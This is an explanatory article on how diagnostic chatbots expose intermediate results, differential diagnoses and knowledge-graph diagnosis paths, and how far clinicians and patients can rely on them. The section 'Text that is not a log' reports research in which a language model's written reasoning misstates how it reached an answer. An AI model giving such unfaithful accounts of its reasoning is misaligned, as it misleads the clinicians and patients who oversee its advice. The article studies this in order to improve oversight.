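# Showing how a medical chatbot reached its diagnosis: intermediate results, diagnosis paths and their value to clinicians and patients

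## What a diagnostic chatbot does and what it can show

A diagnostic chatbot is a program that talks with a person about symptoms and suggests which illness might explain them. Researchers build these programs for patients who want advice and for clinicians who want help with diagnosis and prescribing. Most return only a reply, either another question or advice. Some can also show some intermediate results, such as the symptoms they recorded or a list of possible diseases.

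### The loop of a consultation

A consultation with a diagnostic chatbot is a loop. The patient writes a message, and the system records the medically relevant parts as findings, such as symptoms the patient has or denies and test results. It then estimates which diseases could be responsible. If the estimate is still too uncertain, the system asks a question and the loop starts again. Otherwise, it gives its advice.

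A differential diagnosis is a list, usually ranked, of the diseases that could explain a patient's findings. Doctors use it to decide what to ask next. For example, a doctor who suspects gastritis (an inflamed stomach lining) but cannot yet rule out a chronically inflamed gallbladder will first ask about tests that would exclude the gallbladder problem, and only then ask more about the stomach symptoms.

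Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *“My nose is running.” “Are you also coughing?”*, built a system in which each turn of this loop can be inspected. It stores every symptom as 1 if the patient has it, −1 if the patient does not, and 0 if unknown, and uses these numbers to calculate a probability for each disease. Once the highest probability passes a fixed threshold, or the permitted number of turns runs out, the system announces a diagnosis. Otherwise it asks about another symptom, either to confirm the leading disease or to tell two similar diseases apart. In one example, pneumonia stood at 0.49, the system asked about rales (crackling sounds in the lungs, typical of pneumonia), and the positive answer raised the probability to 0.97. In another, hand-foot-and-mouth disease and an upper respiratory infection were both likely. Both cause fever, so the system asked instead about herpes,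 which points to hand-foot-and-mouth disease. The "patient" in these trials was a simulator that answered from a medical record, so it could answer questions about signs such as rales.

Many newer chatbots instead run on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as taking in a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and putting out new tokens one at a time. It can hold a whole consultation without keeping a separate list of findings or diseases. Any weighing of diseases happens in a neural network, a very large set of calculations whose settings come from training.

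Some systems display one part of that arithmetic, the attention weights. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of one item's information a neural network mixes into another's. If a patient writes "the pain comes at night and it burns", the network might process the word "it" by giving "pain" a weight of 0.7 and spreading the remaining 0.3 over the other words, so most of the information mixed into "it" comes from "pain". A diagnostic system can also compute attention weights between a patient's findings and the entries in a medical database, and a developer can then print the entries with the highest weights.

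### A patient with pain in the upper abdomen

*Medical Dialogue Generation via Intuitive-then-Analytical Differential Diagnosis* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates its chatbot, IADDx, with a dialogue between a doctor and a patient. For a week the patient has had an occasional, subtle pain in the centre of the upper abdomen, which sometimes reaches the back. Last night the patient's chest felt tight and their throat heavy, "almost like acid reflux", the rise of stomach acid into the gullet. The doctor asks about acid reflux, heartburn and burping. The patient has noticed no acid reflux but has felt a slight burning since yesterday, now and then in the back as well, which has eased since a dose of medicine today. The discomfort woke the patient several times in the night.

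The patient gives no other information, such as the name of the medicine, their age or whether they have had heart trouble before.

A chatbot can show three kinds of information about a case like this. The first is an intermediate result, a readable output the system computes before it replies, such as a recorded finding or a list of candidate diseases. For this patient, IADDx listed four candidates: reflux esophagitis (a gullet inflamed by reflux), gastroesophageal reflux, bile reflux gastritis and duodenogastric reflux (the contents of the small intestine flowing back into the stomach).

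A diagnosis path is a chain of linked entities from a knowledge graph, shown as the reason for a diagnosis. An entity is a named medical item, such as an organ, a disease or a symptom. A knowledge graph is a network that links entities by the relations between them, such as "disease has symptom". Here the path ran from the digestive system to the stomach, then to reflux esophagitis and gastroesophageal reflux, and then to the symptoms of upper abdominal pain, burning behind the breastbone, and acid reflux.

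Written reasoning, which researchers call chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a language model produces with its answer. In an invented example for this patient, a model writes that burning in the upper abdomen with discomfort at night suggests reflux, that tightness in the chest could also come from the heart, and that the patient should have the heart checked before settling for an antacid. Written reasoning reads much like a note from one doctor to another, and it is the only one of these displays that a person can follow without learning notation.

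### Who is reading

Xu and colleagues present their list and path as helpful to both clinicians and patients, although the two groups have different jobs to do. They illustrate the benefit with only the dialogue above, and the three physicians in their evaluation scored the chatbot's replies, not the displays.

A clinician checking the chatbot's advice can examine the patient, order a test and compare the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses with the one a physician would have drawn up. In this case, a clinician might notice that all four candidates are digestive conditions and none involve the heart, although the patient reported a tight chest. This omission is easier to see in a list than in a reply that only says "I suspect reflux disease".

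The patient has to decide whether to take the medicine, wait, or go to an emergency department. Few patients can tell whether a differential diagnosis is complete, but they know what they felt and what they wrote. The path above ends in acid reflux, among other symptoms, and this patient had told the doctor that there was none to speak of. A patient could object to that at once, while a busy clinician might miss it. But a patient might also take the orderly chain from organ to disease to symptom as a sign that the diagnosis is settled. So a display that helps one group may not help the other, and findings about clinicians cannot be assumed to hold for patients without further testing.

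### MYCIN and the wish for reasons

People have wanted medical programs that can explain their advice for about fifty years. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University began developing in 1972, advised physicians on which bacterium was probably causing a severe infection and which antibiotic to give. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules obtained from human specialists. A rule had the form "if these conditions hold, then there is evidence of this strength for that conclusion". *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes a consultation program that questioned the physician and an explanation program that justified what the consultation program had done.

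*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital and the physician types WHY instead of answering. The program prints its current goal, which is to determine the category of the organism. It then lists what it has already established: the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. Finally, it prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the organism has these properties and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. A second WHY takes the physician one level up, to the rule that needs the category in order to identify the organism. HOW works in the opposite direction, from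 a conclusion to its basis. When the physician asks how the program concluded that the organism can live with or without oxygen, it names the rule it used. When asked about the staining result, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

MYCIN took these answers from a record it built during each consultation, which its developers called a history tree. The tree held every goal, the rules the program had tried for that goal, and whether each rule had succeeded or, if not, which condition had failed. To answer a question about the case, the program looked up the relevant part of the tree and filled in an English template, so the physician read an account of rules that had actually run.

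The feature began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, who wrote MYCIN as a doctoral project, had added a command that displayed the current rule in program code, and the group realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician. The developers' retrospective, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, credits a 1973 essay by G. A. Gorry of M.I.T. with a strong influence on what followed. Gorry wanted the program to show each step of a deduction, and each fact behind it, so that physicians could correct its mistakes. The retrospective lists the purposes of explanation as understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. The last two can conflict with Gorry's aim, because a developer who wants physicians to accept a program has reason to prefer explanations that win their agreement, while correcting the program requires them to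 disagree with it at times.

Replaying the rules had its own limits. One MYCIN rule forbade tetracycline, an antibiotic, for children under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the program held no record of this reason, so it could show that it had used the rule but could not justify it. It also could not give a medical reason for the order of its questions, which often depended only on the order in which the developers had typed in the rules. A physician who already knew the medicine could judge such a replay, but a student often could not, and a patient would probably have done no better.

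Physicians said they wanted explanations. In 1980, Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* surveyed 146 of them on what a consultation program should be able to do, with ratings from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. More than half of the respondents had signed up for a course on medical computing, so they were not representative of the profession, and a survey of what physicians want cannot show that explanations help. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* reports that no hospital used MYCIN routinely with patients, partly because a consultation could take half an hour or more at a terminal. MYCIN's developers conceded that without controlled studies in a clinic they could not prove that explanations made a difference.

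### Text that is not a log

A language model does not keep a history tree. It generates its written reasoning token by token, by the same process as its answer, and nothing in that process checks the reasoning against the model's underlying calculations.

Two small examples show how a language model's text can differ from its internal computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model wrote "Austin". The researchers found internal activity that stood for Texas, and when they replaced it with the activity for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". The model had therefore used an intermediate step that its text never mentioned. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from the same research in which the model described its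 method wrongly. To add 36 and 59, the model combined ordinary addition with a kind of look-up table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the result, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Written reasoning can also change the answer that follows it, because each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Still, the examples show that a reader cannot rely on the text as a record of how the model reached its answer, the way a physician could rely on MYCIN's. The text may be faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the output, or merely plausible, meaning that a human reader finds it convincing.

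Readers tend to assume that a model's written reasoning is a true account of its computation, according to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason. Some developers of medical AI assume this too. Barez and colleagues classified 1,000 recent papers that work with written reasoning. Of the 35 on medicine, 14 based their method or their case for safety on that assumption.

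That premise is important because the case for showing a chatbot's reasoning is still largely Gorry's. It concerns oversight, a person's ability to notice that an AI's advice is wrong and to stop or correct it. The argument is that the display reveals what led the system to its advice, so a clinician who knows the medicine, or a patient who knows what they felt, can spot a wrong step, and that this person will reject or correct bad advice more often than someone who saw only the advice, without also rejecting good advice.

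## Intermediate results: findings, candidate diseases and the next question

Whether an intermediate result reveals what led to the advice depends on how the developers connected the parts of the system.

An intermediate result is, by definition, readable and produced before the reply. This excludes the rows of numbers inside a neural network and any explanation the system writes afterwards. But an intermediate result may have no influence on the reply. A chatbot could show a list of diseases and then write its advice from the conversation alone, in which case a clinician who checked the list would learn nothing about the advice. If the later steps do depend on the list, an error in it means the reply may be wrong too, and correcting the list may correct the reply. To test whether the later steps depend on an intermediate result, one can change the result and see whether they change too.

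### How IADDx builds its list

IADDx, the chatbot that listed four reflux conditions for the patient with upper abdominal pain, dates from early 2024. Its parts are small by today's standards, and its developers trained them on a single graphics card. But it is still a useful example because almost every stage produces readable output.

The system first sorts the conversation into the four parts of a SOAP note, a common format for medical records. The subjective part holds what the patient reports, such as "vomited three times", and the objective part holds measurements and test results. The assessment is the diagnosis, and the plan covers treatment and next steps. A large language model such as GPT-4 does this after seeing a few examples, and it leaves out anything without medical content. In the running example, the patient's burning since yesterday would go under "subjective", while "objective"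 would stay empty because nobody has examined the patient.

IADDx then joins the first three parts into a search query. It leaves out the plan, which comes after a diagnosis. The query goes to two collections, one of earlier patients' cases and one of encyclopedia articles about diseases. A neural network turns each text into a row of numbers, and the similarity between two rows gives a relevance score. Each earlier case passes its score to every disease that the patient in it had. If several cases share a disease, the disease keeps the highest score. IADDx averages this with the score of the disease's own article:

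relevance = (best score among similar cases + score of the disease article) / 2

As a hypothetical example, if the most similar earlier patient with reflux esophagitis scored 0.8 and the article on the disease scored 0.6, the disease would get a relevance of 0.7. Using the articles means that diseases no earlier patient had can still be considered. The 50 diseases with the highest relevance form the preliminary list.

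Fifty candidates are too many to be useful. In the second stage, a classifier combines the findings with a graph of medical entities, gives each of the 50 diseases a probability, and keeps those that pass a threshold of 0.8. It calculates each probability separately, so the probabilities need not add up to 1 and several diseases can pass. Xu and colleagues chose 0.8 because it gave the best match with the labelled diseases in a set of dialogues reserved for tuning. They did not choose it to ensure that every disease on the final list is at least 80% likely, though a doctor might read it that way.

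To write the reply, IADDx also predicts what a doctor would do next, choosing from ten options such as asking about the present illness. It uses the predicted step and the diseases on the list to decide which encyclopedia passages to fetch. If the next step is to ask about the present illness, for instance, it fetches the passage on a disease's symptoms. The reply generator receives five passages and the conversation, so the list affects the reply only through the passages it helps select.

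### Whether the reply depends on the list

An ablation removes one part of a system to see whether the output changes. Xu and colleagues ran ablations on two collections of Chinese medical dialogues: MedDG, which centres on 12 digestive diseases, and KaMed, which covers nearly 100 hospital departments.

| Version of IADDx | MedDG: disease F1 | MedDG: BLEU-1 | KaMed: disease F1 | KaMed: BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
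| Complete | 43.50 | 43.17 | 50.23 | 40.98 |
| Without the second stage | 37.01 | 43.02 | 40.26 | 40.74 |
| Without any list of diseases | – | 42.21 | – | 39.03 |

Disease F1 compares the system's list with the diseases the dataset gives for the dialogue. It is high only if the list contains most of those diseases and few others. BLEU-1 measures how many words of the generated reply also occur in the real doctor's reply. Neither score measures whether the patient received good advice. A reply that gives the right advice in different words gets a low BLEU-1, and one that copies the doctor's phrasing but names the wrong disease can get a high one.

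Removing the list altogether lowers BLEU-1 by about one point on MedDG and two on KaMed, so the list contributes something to the reply. Without the second stage (the middle row), IADDx uses the top five diseases from its preliminary list. This lowers the list's disease F1 by about 6.5 points on MedDG and 10 on KaMed, but BLEU-1 falls by only 0.15 and 0.24. Either the reply hardly depends on how good the list is, or BLEU-1 is too crude to measure the difference. In both cases, a mistake in the list gives a reader little reason to conclude that the reply is wrong too.

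For the example patient, IADDx listed four diseases, but its reply named only gastroesophageal reflux disease and recommended three medicines for it. Xu and colleagues write that the system "can implicitly select the most likely disease", which means no readable step shows the selection. Two of the four candidates fit the reply, and IADDx dropped the other two without explanation. The reply generator also received the conversation as input, and the conversation alone pointed to reflux. BART, a comparison model with no disease list, also gave gastroesophageal reflux disease as its suspected diagnosis, so IADDx might have given the same diagnosis with a different list or none.

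In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test by editing intermediate results and checking whether the answer changed to match. They gave 12 language models four tasks outside medicine. In one, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking checklist items as true or false and adding up the points. Each task had a fixed rule for deriving the answer from the intermediate result, so every edit implied exactly one correct new answer.

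Before the edits, the models' answers often agreed with their own checklists, but the share that agreed both before and after an edit was 18 to 23 percentage points lower, on average, in three of the four tasks. The models also tended to follow an edit more readily when it introduced an error than when it corrected one. This could make it harder for a clinician to fix a chatbot's answer by correcting one of its findings. Instructing the models to treat the edited version as authoritative helped only slightly and inconsistently. Having the model pass its checklist to a small program that worked out the answer worked better, shrinking the gap to less than three points in most cases.

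The percentages may not hold for current medical chatbots, because the experiment used open models, many of them small, and a diagnosis follows less mechanically from findings than a grade does from a checklist. But the experiment shows that a model can produce an intermediate result that agrees with its answer without relying on that result to reach the answer.

### Choosing the next question

The next question is also an intermediate result, one that every patient sees and that affects accuracy. In *SymptomAI* (2026), a study of a chatbot for everyday symptoms, accuracy was 27.57% higher on average when the system asked follow-up questions than when users decided for themselves what to mention.

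Some systems choose the question by calculating its information gain, which is the amount by which the answer should reduce the uncertainty about the diagnosis. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each candidate disease, and the sum runs over all candidates. Two equally likely diseases have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain diagnosis has an entropy of 0 bits. The information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

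Suppose, with invented numbers, that reflux and heart disease are equally likely, and that discomfort during exertion occurs in 90% of patients with heart disease and 10% of those with reflux. Half of the patients would answer yes, raising the probability of heart disease to 90%, and half would answer no, lowering it to 10%. Either answer reduces the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, a gain of about 0.53 bits. If a symptom instead occurs in 60% of patients with heart disease and 50% of those with reflux, a yes raises the probability of heart disease only to about 55%, and a no lowers it only to about 44%. The gain is about 0.01 bits, so the question is hardly worth asking.

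In *MedKGI*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot around this calculation. A language model proposes candidate diseases (five worked best), and the system collects the symptoms linked to them in a knowledge graph. Each disease's starting probability depends on how close its name is in meaning to the symptoms the patient has confirmed. The patient's answers then update the probabilities. At each turn, the system calculates the information gain of every linked symptom, and the language model asks about those with the highest gain. If the list of candidates stays the same for several turns, the model looks for evidence that could refute its leading hypothesis. If it finds no such evidence to ask for, it gives a diagnosis.

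MedKGI could not reproduce the example above, because its graph records which symptoms a disease has but not how often they occur. Wang and colleagues therefore give all the symptoms of a disease the same probability, 1 divided by the number of symptoms linked to it. Each symptom gets 25% if the disease has four linked symptoms and 5% if it has twenty. The calculated gain thus depends partly on how many symptoms the graph lists. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their simplifications can lead to poorer questions.

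Even so, the calculated gain used to choose questions clearly affects the outcome, unlike the list in IADDx. In simulated consultations based on medical exam cases, MedKGI reached the right diagnosis 69.81% of the time, after 9.11 rounds on average. When it picked symptoms at random, accuracy fell to 31.13% and the consultations took 19.25 rounds. When it picked the symptoms with the most links in the graph, accuracy was 47.17%. The simulated patients were cooperative and coherent, however, which real patients often are not.

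*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) takes the probabilities from the language model itself. The model lists candidate diseases with confidence scores and drafts several questions. Some could refute the leading diagnosis, some could confirm a less likely one, and one explores something new. The system then picks the question with the highest expected gain. It treats confusing two kinds of pneumonia as less serious than confusing unrelated diseases. In one example, a 50-year-old man has had severe pain in the lower chest for an hour. A chatbot without this selection step asked ten questions, mostly about the heart, lungs and blood vessels, and diagnosed a heart condition. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to the back, whether the man had vomited, and whether he had drunk alcohol recently, and correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis. Over 469 simulated cases, the improvement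 was a more modest 5.7 percentage points.

Information gain has two limits. First, it covers only the diseases on the list. All four of IADDx's candidates for the patient in the running example were digestive, so a system that calculated gains from that list would assign no value to ruling out heart disease. Second, it ignores how dangerous each disease is. If heart disease were on the list at 5% and reflux had the other 95%, even a question that determined which one the patient had would gain only 0.29 bits. A doctor would still ask it first, because overlooking a heart attack can kill the patient.

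### Questions without a calculation

Other systems leave the choice of question to the language model. *MeDxAgent* (2026) prompts the model to act as an experienced physician and gives it the top three diagnoses and a report on missing evidence. The model must then ask the one question that "best distinguishes" between the three, but no step calculates whether the question does so.

Language models are not especially good at choosing the next question. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with a decision tree that always picked the question that would reduce uncertainty the most. GPT-5.6 asked more questions and got less information from each. In simulated patients with two equally severe diseases, it found the disease whose symptoms opened the consultation about twice as often as the other. This is a form of anchoring, or staying too close to the first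 diagnosis. When made to continue for up to twenty questions, the model mostly added wrong diagnoses. It still did worse than the tree when given the complete record, so poor questions explain only part of the failure.

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, found a similar weakness in 32 models that worked through 20 difficult blood cancer cases. The models had to request each piece of information over three rounds. They averaged 66.6% for their diagnoses but only 43.6% for weighing the alternatives, which was every model's weakest skill. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 were still not fully right by the third round. That figure somewhat overstates how often the models stuck with early errors, because the third round required a more precise diagnosis. The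 strongest models recovered from most of their early errors. Still, readers of a language model's differential should probably trust the first entry more than the ones below it.

### A system bound by its own numbers

In *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026), the language model only translates between the patient and a separate statistical program, which makes the diagnosis. The language model turns the patient's answer into a finding, a value and one of five levels of confidence, so that "I think I had a fever" counts for less than a plain yes. The program then updates the probability of each disease and selects the question with the highest expected gain, which the language model phrases for the patient. The language model does not receive the probabilities. The program gives a diagnosis if a disease's probability passes a set threshold, and gives none if the questions run out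 first. The log of each turn shows the earlier probabilities, the new finding and the updated probabilities. Like MYCIN's history tree, it records steps that actually determined the result.

The separation does not have to reduce accuracy. MoBayes correctly diagnosed 82 of 100 simulated patients, while the best of several competing methods using the same small language model correctly diagnosed 60. MoBayes had an advantage in this comparison because its symptom frequencies came from about a million records in the same synthetic collection. On 100 cases derived from medical exams, MoBayes got 70 right and the best competitor got 80.

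The drawback is that MoBayes can diagnose only the diseases in its database and cannot use anything a patient mentions beyond the answer to its question. If the patient mentioned a tight chest while answering a question about burping, MoBayes would not use that information.

### What a reader can do with each result

A recorded finding is the easiest result to correct, because the patient knows what they felt. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a Google research chatbot that ends its interview by summarising what it has gathered and asking the patient whether the summary is accurate. A physician then sees the full transcript next to a SOAP note and can edit any part of the note. If the note listed acid reflux for the example patient, the physician could see in the transcript that the patient denied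 having it and delete the entry.

The effect of the correction depends on when it is made and how the chatbot is designed. While g-AMIE tests its candidate diagnoses, it uses a running summary and the current list of candidates to choose each new question, so a wrong finding can influence the rest of the interview before the patient has a chance to object. The version of the chatbot in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) keeps its summary and differential from one visit to the next, so an uncorrected error could persist too. In MoBayes, changing a finding from yes to no would directly change the probabilities of the diseases. In IADDx, it would change the search for similar cases, but the reply generator would still read the original conversation.

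A clinician who notices that a disease is missing from the list of candidates also needs to know which diseases the system can list. Heart disease may be missing because the system considered it and found it unlikely, in which case the clinician can examine the evidence and disagree. But if the database doesn't include heart disease, the clinician can't infer anything about the patient from its absence.

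When a chatbot asks a question, it is useful to show which two diseases the question should separate and how each answer would affect the diagnosis. A patient who learns that a question about exertion concerns the heart might remember getting breathless on the stairs last week. A clinician could see that the system is still choosing between two kinds of reflux and ask about the heart instead. MedKGI, MedClarify and MoBayes all calculate the numbers needed for this display. A chatbot that is prompted to choose its questions can only write an explanation of why it asked, which needs the same scrutiny as any other written reasoning.

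## Entity graphs and diagnosis paths: how they are made

A list of candidate diseases shows what a system considered but gives no reasons, whereas a diagnosis path offers one. These paths look similar on screen, as medical terms joined by arrows, but developers make them in very different ways. Some extract them from a neural network's attention weights, others search a knowledge graph, and others have a language model write them. A wrong arrow may therefore indicate a fault in the diagnosis in one system, but only an error in the underlying database in another.

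### Paths read from attention weights

The path for the patient with upper abdominal pain ran from the digestive system to the stomach, then to two reflux diseases and their symptoms. IADDx derived it from attention weights over a graph that Xu and colleagues built from body systems, organs, diseases and symptoms. They took the systems and organs from anatomy, and the diseases and symptoms from an online medical encyclopedia that specialists edit. They used a language model to decide which organs each disease affects. This may explain why the path attaches reflux esophagitis to the stomach, although the inflamed organ is the gullet. A doctor could defend the link because the acid comes from the stomach, but a doctor drawing the path by hand would probably have run it through the gullet.

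For each patient, IADDx uses only part of the graph, namely the entities on the paths of the 50 diseases in its preliminary list. It turns every entity's name into a row of numbers and then mixes in some information from the entity's neighbours:

new row for entity i = σ(Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W eⱼ)

Here eⱼ is the original row of neighbour j, and W is a grid of numbers the network learned in training. The attention weight αᵢⱼ sets how much neighbour j contributes, and the weights of all an entity's neighbours add up to 1. The function σ transforms the result. After this step, the row for "stomach" contains information about the diseases linked to it, and the row for "reflux esophagitis" contains information about its symptoms.

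IADDx then compares the patient's findings with the entities:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q has one row for each finding and K one row for each entity, so multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives a score for every pair of finding and entity. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of a row, keeps the scores in a manageable range. Softmax then turns each finding's scores into attention weights that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. In an invented example, "slight burning since yesterday" scores 2 against "burning behind the breastbone", 1 against "acid reflux" and 0 against "cough", which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

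These weights feed into the probability of each disease j:

pⱼ = sigmoid(Σᵢ [AVO]ᵢⱼ)

V holds the information that each entity contributes, and A blends it for each finding. O converts the blend into one score per disease. The formula then adds the scores from all findings, and the sigmoid function turns each disease's total into a probability between 0 and 1. Attention is therefore part of the calculation that produces the list of diseases, but that alone does not make a path drawn from attention faithful.

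Training also pushes the weights in a chosen direction. The network learns by reducing a total error:

L = L_d + 0.5 ‖A − A′‖²

L_d measures mistakes in the disease probabilities. The other term adds up the squared differences between the attention weights and a target, A′, which Xu and colleagues describe as "the desired distribution of attention". If the target in the example above were 0.5 for the burning, 0.5 for acid reflux and 0 for cough, the squared differences would total about 0.10. So the network learns both to diagnose and to give more weight to the entities that its developers consider good reasons.

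This could be how "acid reflux" got into the path of a patient who had noticed none. If the target favours the typical symptoms of the correct disease, the network learns to attend to those symptoms whether or not a particular patient has them. A simpler possibility is that the network may have treated the patient's denial as similar to the symptom because the denial contains the words "acid reflux".

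To draw the path, IADDx picks the entities with high attention weights and puts them in the order of the graph: system, organ, disease, symptom. The arrows come from the graph, because the classifier weighs all the entities at once and never moves from an organ to a disease. A reader could easily mistake the path for a series of decisions, in which IADDx first settled on the digestive tract and then on the stomach.

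The path also leaves out two of the four diseases IADDx listed for this patient, bile reflux gastritis and duodenogastric reflux, so the reader can't see why they were listed. It omits the patient's tight chest as well.

The graph adds little to the accuracy of the list. When Xu and colleagues removed it and classified diseases from the findings alone, disease F1 fell by 0.89 on MedDG and 0.71 on KaMed, and the classifier kept about nine-tenths of its advantage over the preliminary list. BLEU-1, the word-overlap score, fell by only 0.04 and 0.12. A doctor who corrected an error in the graph would therefore have little reason to expect different advice.

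### Paths computed on a graph

Searching a graph produces a path that someone can retrace step by step. *DIAGLINK* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 with PrimeKG, a large biomedical knowledge graph. GPT-4.1 interviews the patient and proposes three diseases, and a search of the graph also yields three. A physician sees the final candidates with paths that connect them to the patient's symptoms. The patient sees no diagnosis until the physician sends one.

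Before the search, GPT-4.1 extracts the symptoms from the patient's history. The system matches each symptom to the node in the graph whose name is closest in meaning. If even the closest name is not similar enough, the symptom drops out of the calculation. Every disease with a direct link to at least one matched symptom becomes a candidate and receives a score:

score(disease) = Σ 1 / distance(disease, symptom)

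The distance is the smallest number of links between the disease and a symptom, and the sum includes all matched symptoms. A symptom with no path from the disease adds nothing to the sum.

Suppose a patient has three symptoms. One disease is one link away from two of them and three links away from the third, so its score is 1 + 1 + 1/3 = 2.33. Another disease is two links away from two of the symptoms and one link away from the other, so its score is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.0. The first disease ranks higher, which seems right, because it directly accounts for two symptoms and the second for only one.

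With more symptoms, indirect connections can outweigh direct ones. If a patient has five symptoms, a disease at distances 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4 scores 2.75, while one at distances 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2 scores 3.0. The second disease ranks higher although it has a direct link to only one symptom. Whether that makes medical sense depends on the entities along the path. A connection of two links might run from a rare disease to the broader disease it belongs to, and from there to a symptom that both produce, or it might run through an unrelated condition that happens to be linked to both the disease and the symptom. The formula values both connections at one half. It also gives tiredness, which occurs in hundreds of diseases, as much weight as a symptom that occurs in two.

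The score also counts only symptoms. In one test case, the antibiotic nitrofurantoin had scarred the patient's lungs. The patient could not remember the drug's name, but DiagLink recorded that they took a 50 mg antibiotic every night to prevent urinary infections. This was the decisive clue, but it could not raise any disease's score because a medicine is not a symptom. The system's three candidates were all other forms of lung scarring, though it did recommend identifying the antibiotic, which would have led to the right diagnosis.

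GPT-4.1's ratings determine the final ranking. DiagLink combines the diseases from the graph search with those that GPT-4.1 proposed after the interview. For each disease, it collects a definition, the linked symptoms that best match the patient's, and the shortest paths from the disease to all of the patient's symptoms. GPT-4.1 uses this material and the patient's history to rate each disease from 0 to 10, and the physician sees the three with the highest ratings. A disease that scored 2.33 in the search can therefore rank below one that scored 2.0, or be left off the physician's screen.

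As a result, two paths on the same screen can have different origins. If the search found a disease, its paths helped to put it on the list. If GPT-4.1 proposed the disease, the system looked up the paths between it and the known symptoms afterwards. Those paths played no part in suggesting the disease, but they may have influenced its final rating, because GPT-4.1 read them before rating it. The two cases look identical unless the display shows whether the search or GPT-4.1 proposed each disease. Zhou and colleagues list such labels among their design requirements, and physicians would benefit from looking for them.

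### A graph that guides the questions

A graph can also be useful before a chatbot reaches a diagnosis. In *Think Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) built a chatbot that consults a graph before each question. They avoided large biomedical graphs, because the extra information can act as noise, and derived their own from a Korean textbook for the clinical part of the medical licensing exam. It contains 338 diseases and 3,935 links, each connecting a disease to a symptom, cause or risk factor. The textbook lists these separately for each disease, but diseases share them in the graph, so the system can start from one symptom and find all the diseases that produce it.

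At each turn, a language model estimates the probability of all 338 diseases, and the system takes the two most likely. It collects their symptoms, causes and risk factors, then the other diseases that share any of these, along with those diseases' own symptoms, causes and risk factors. To limit the amount of information, it drops any of these other diseases with an estimated probability of 0.5% or less, which leaves about 20 diseases on average. The system then rewrites what remains as plain sentences. A second language model takes these sentences and the conversation as input and generates either a question or up to four diagnoses.

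This design could help fill the gap in IADDx's list for the running example. A system that starts from two reflux diseases and searches for others with the same symptoms could reach heart disease through chest discomfort, if its first estimate for heart disease exceeded 0.5%. That would justify a question about exertion from the second model.

Won and colleagues tested the system on 275 simulated patients based on emergency department records. The simulator described symptoms vaguely, as many real patients do. The table shows the average share of a patient's recorded diseases that the system named first or among its top four.

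| Version | Named first | In the top four | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 14.2% | 21.8% | 7.5 |
| With the graph | 21.8% | 34.3% | 15.3 |
| With the graph and disease estimates | 24.3% | 38.3% | 14.1 |
| Smaller model trained for the task, with both | 25.0% | 41.8% | 6.9 |

The graph made GPT-4.1-mini more accurate but also doubled the length of the conversation, so some of the gain may come from asking more questions. The trained model did slightly better in half as many turns, so long conversations are not necessary. However, the comparison includes no trained model without the graph, so it cannot separate the benefit of the graph from that of the training.

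Even the best version left out more than half of the recorded diseases, partly because the excerpt contained only 56% of the correct diseases by the final turn. A physician who read the excerpt would have seen a neat comparison of about 20 diseases, often without the one the patient had.

Four physicians also played patients in 20 sessions and rated the questions from 1 to 5. The questions averaged 4.25 for how closely they resembled real history-taking but only 3.5 for how necessary they were. The physicians noted that the system sometimes neglected warning signs and past illnesses.

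The excerpt also differs from MedKGI's calculation of information gain, which directly determined the next question. Here, the language model's instructions allow it to choose a question from its own medical knowledge instead. Displaying the excerpt would show readers which links the model was given, but they would still have to guess which one, if any, led to the question.

### Paths written by a language model

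The easiest way to get a path is to ask a language model for one. In *DocCHA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that collects symptoms, asks about the patient's history, and then writes what they call a causal graph. For this last step, they instruct the model to extract the facts from the conversation, infer the most likely diagnosis, and then construct the graph, so the model writes the path to fit a diagnosis it has already made.

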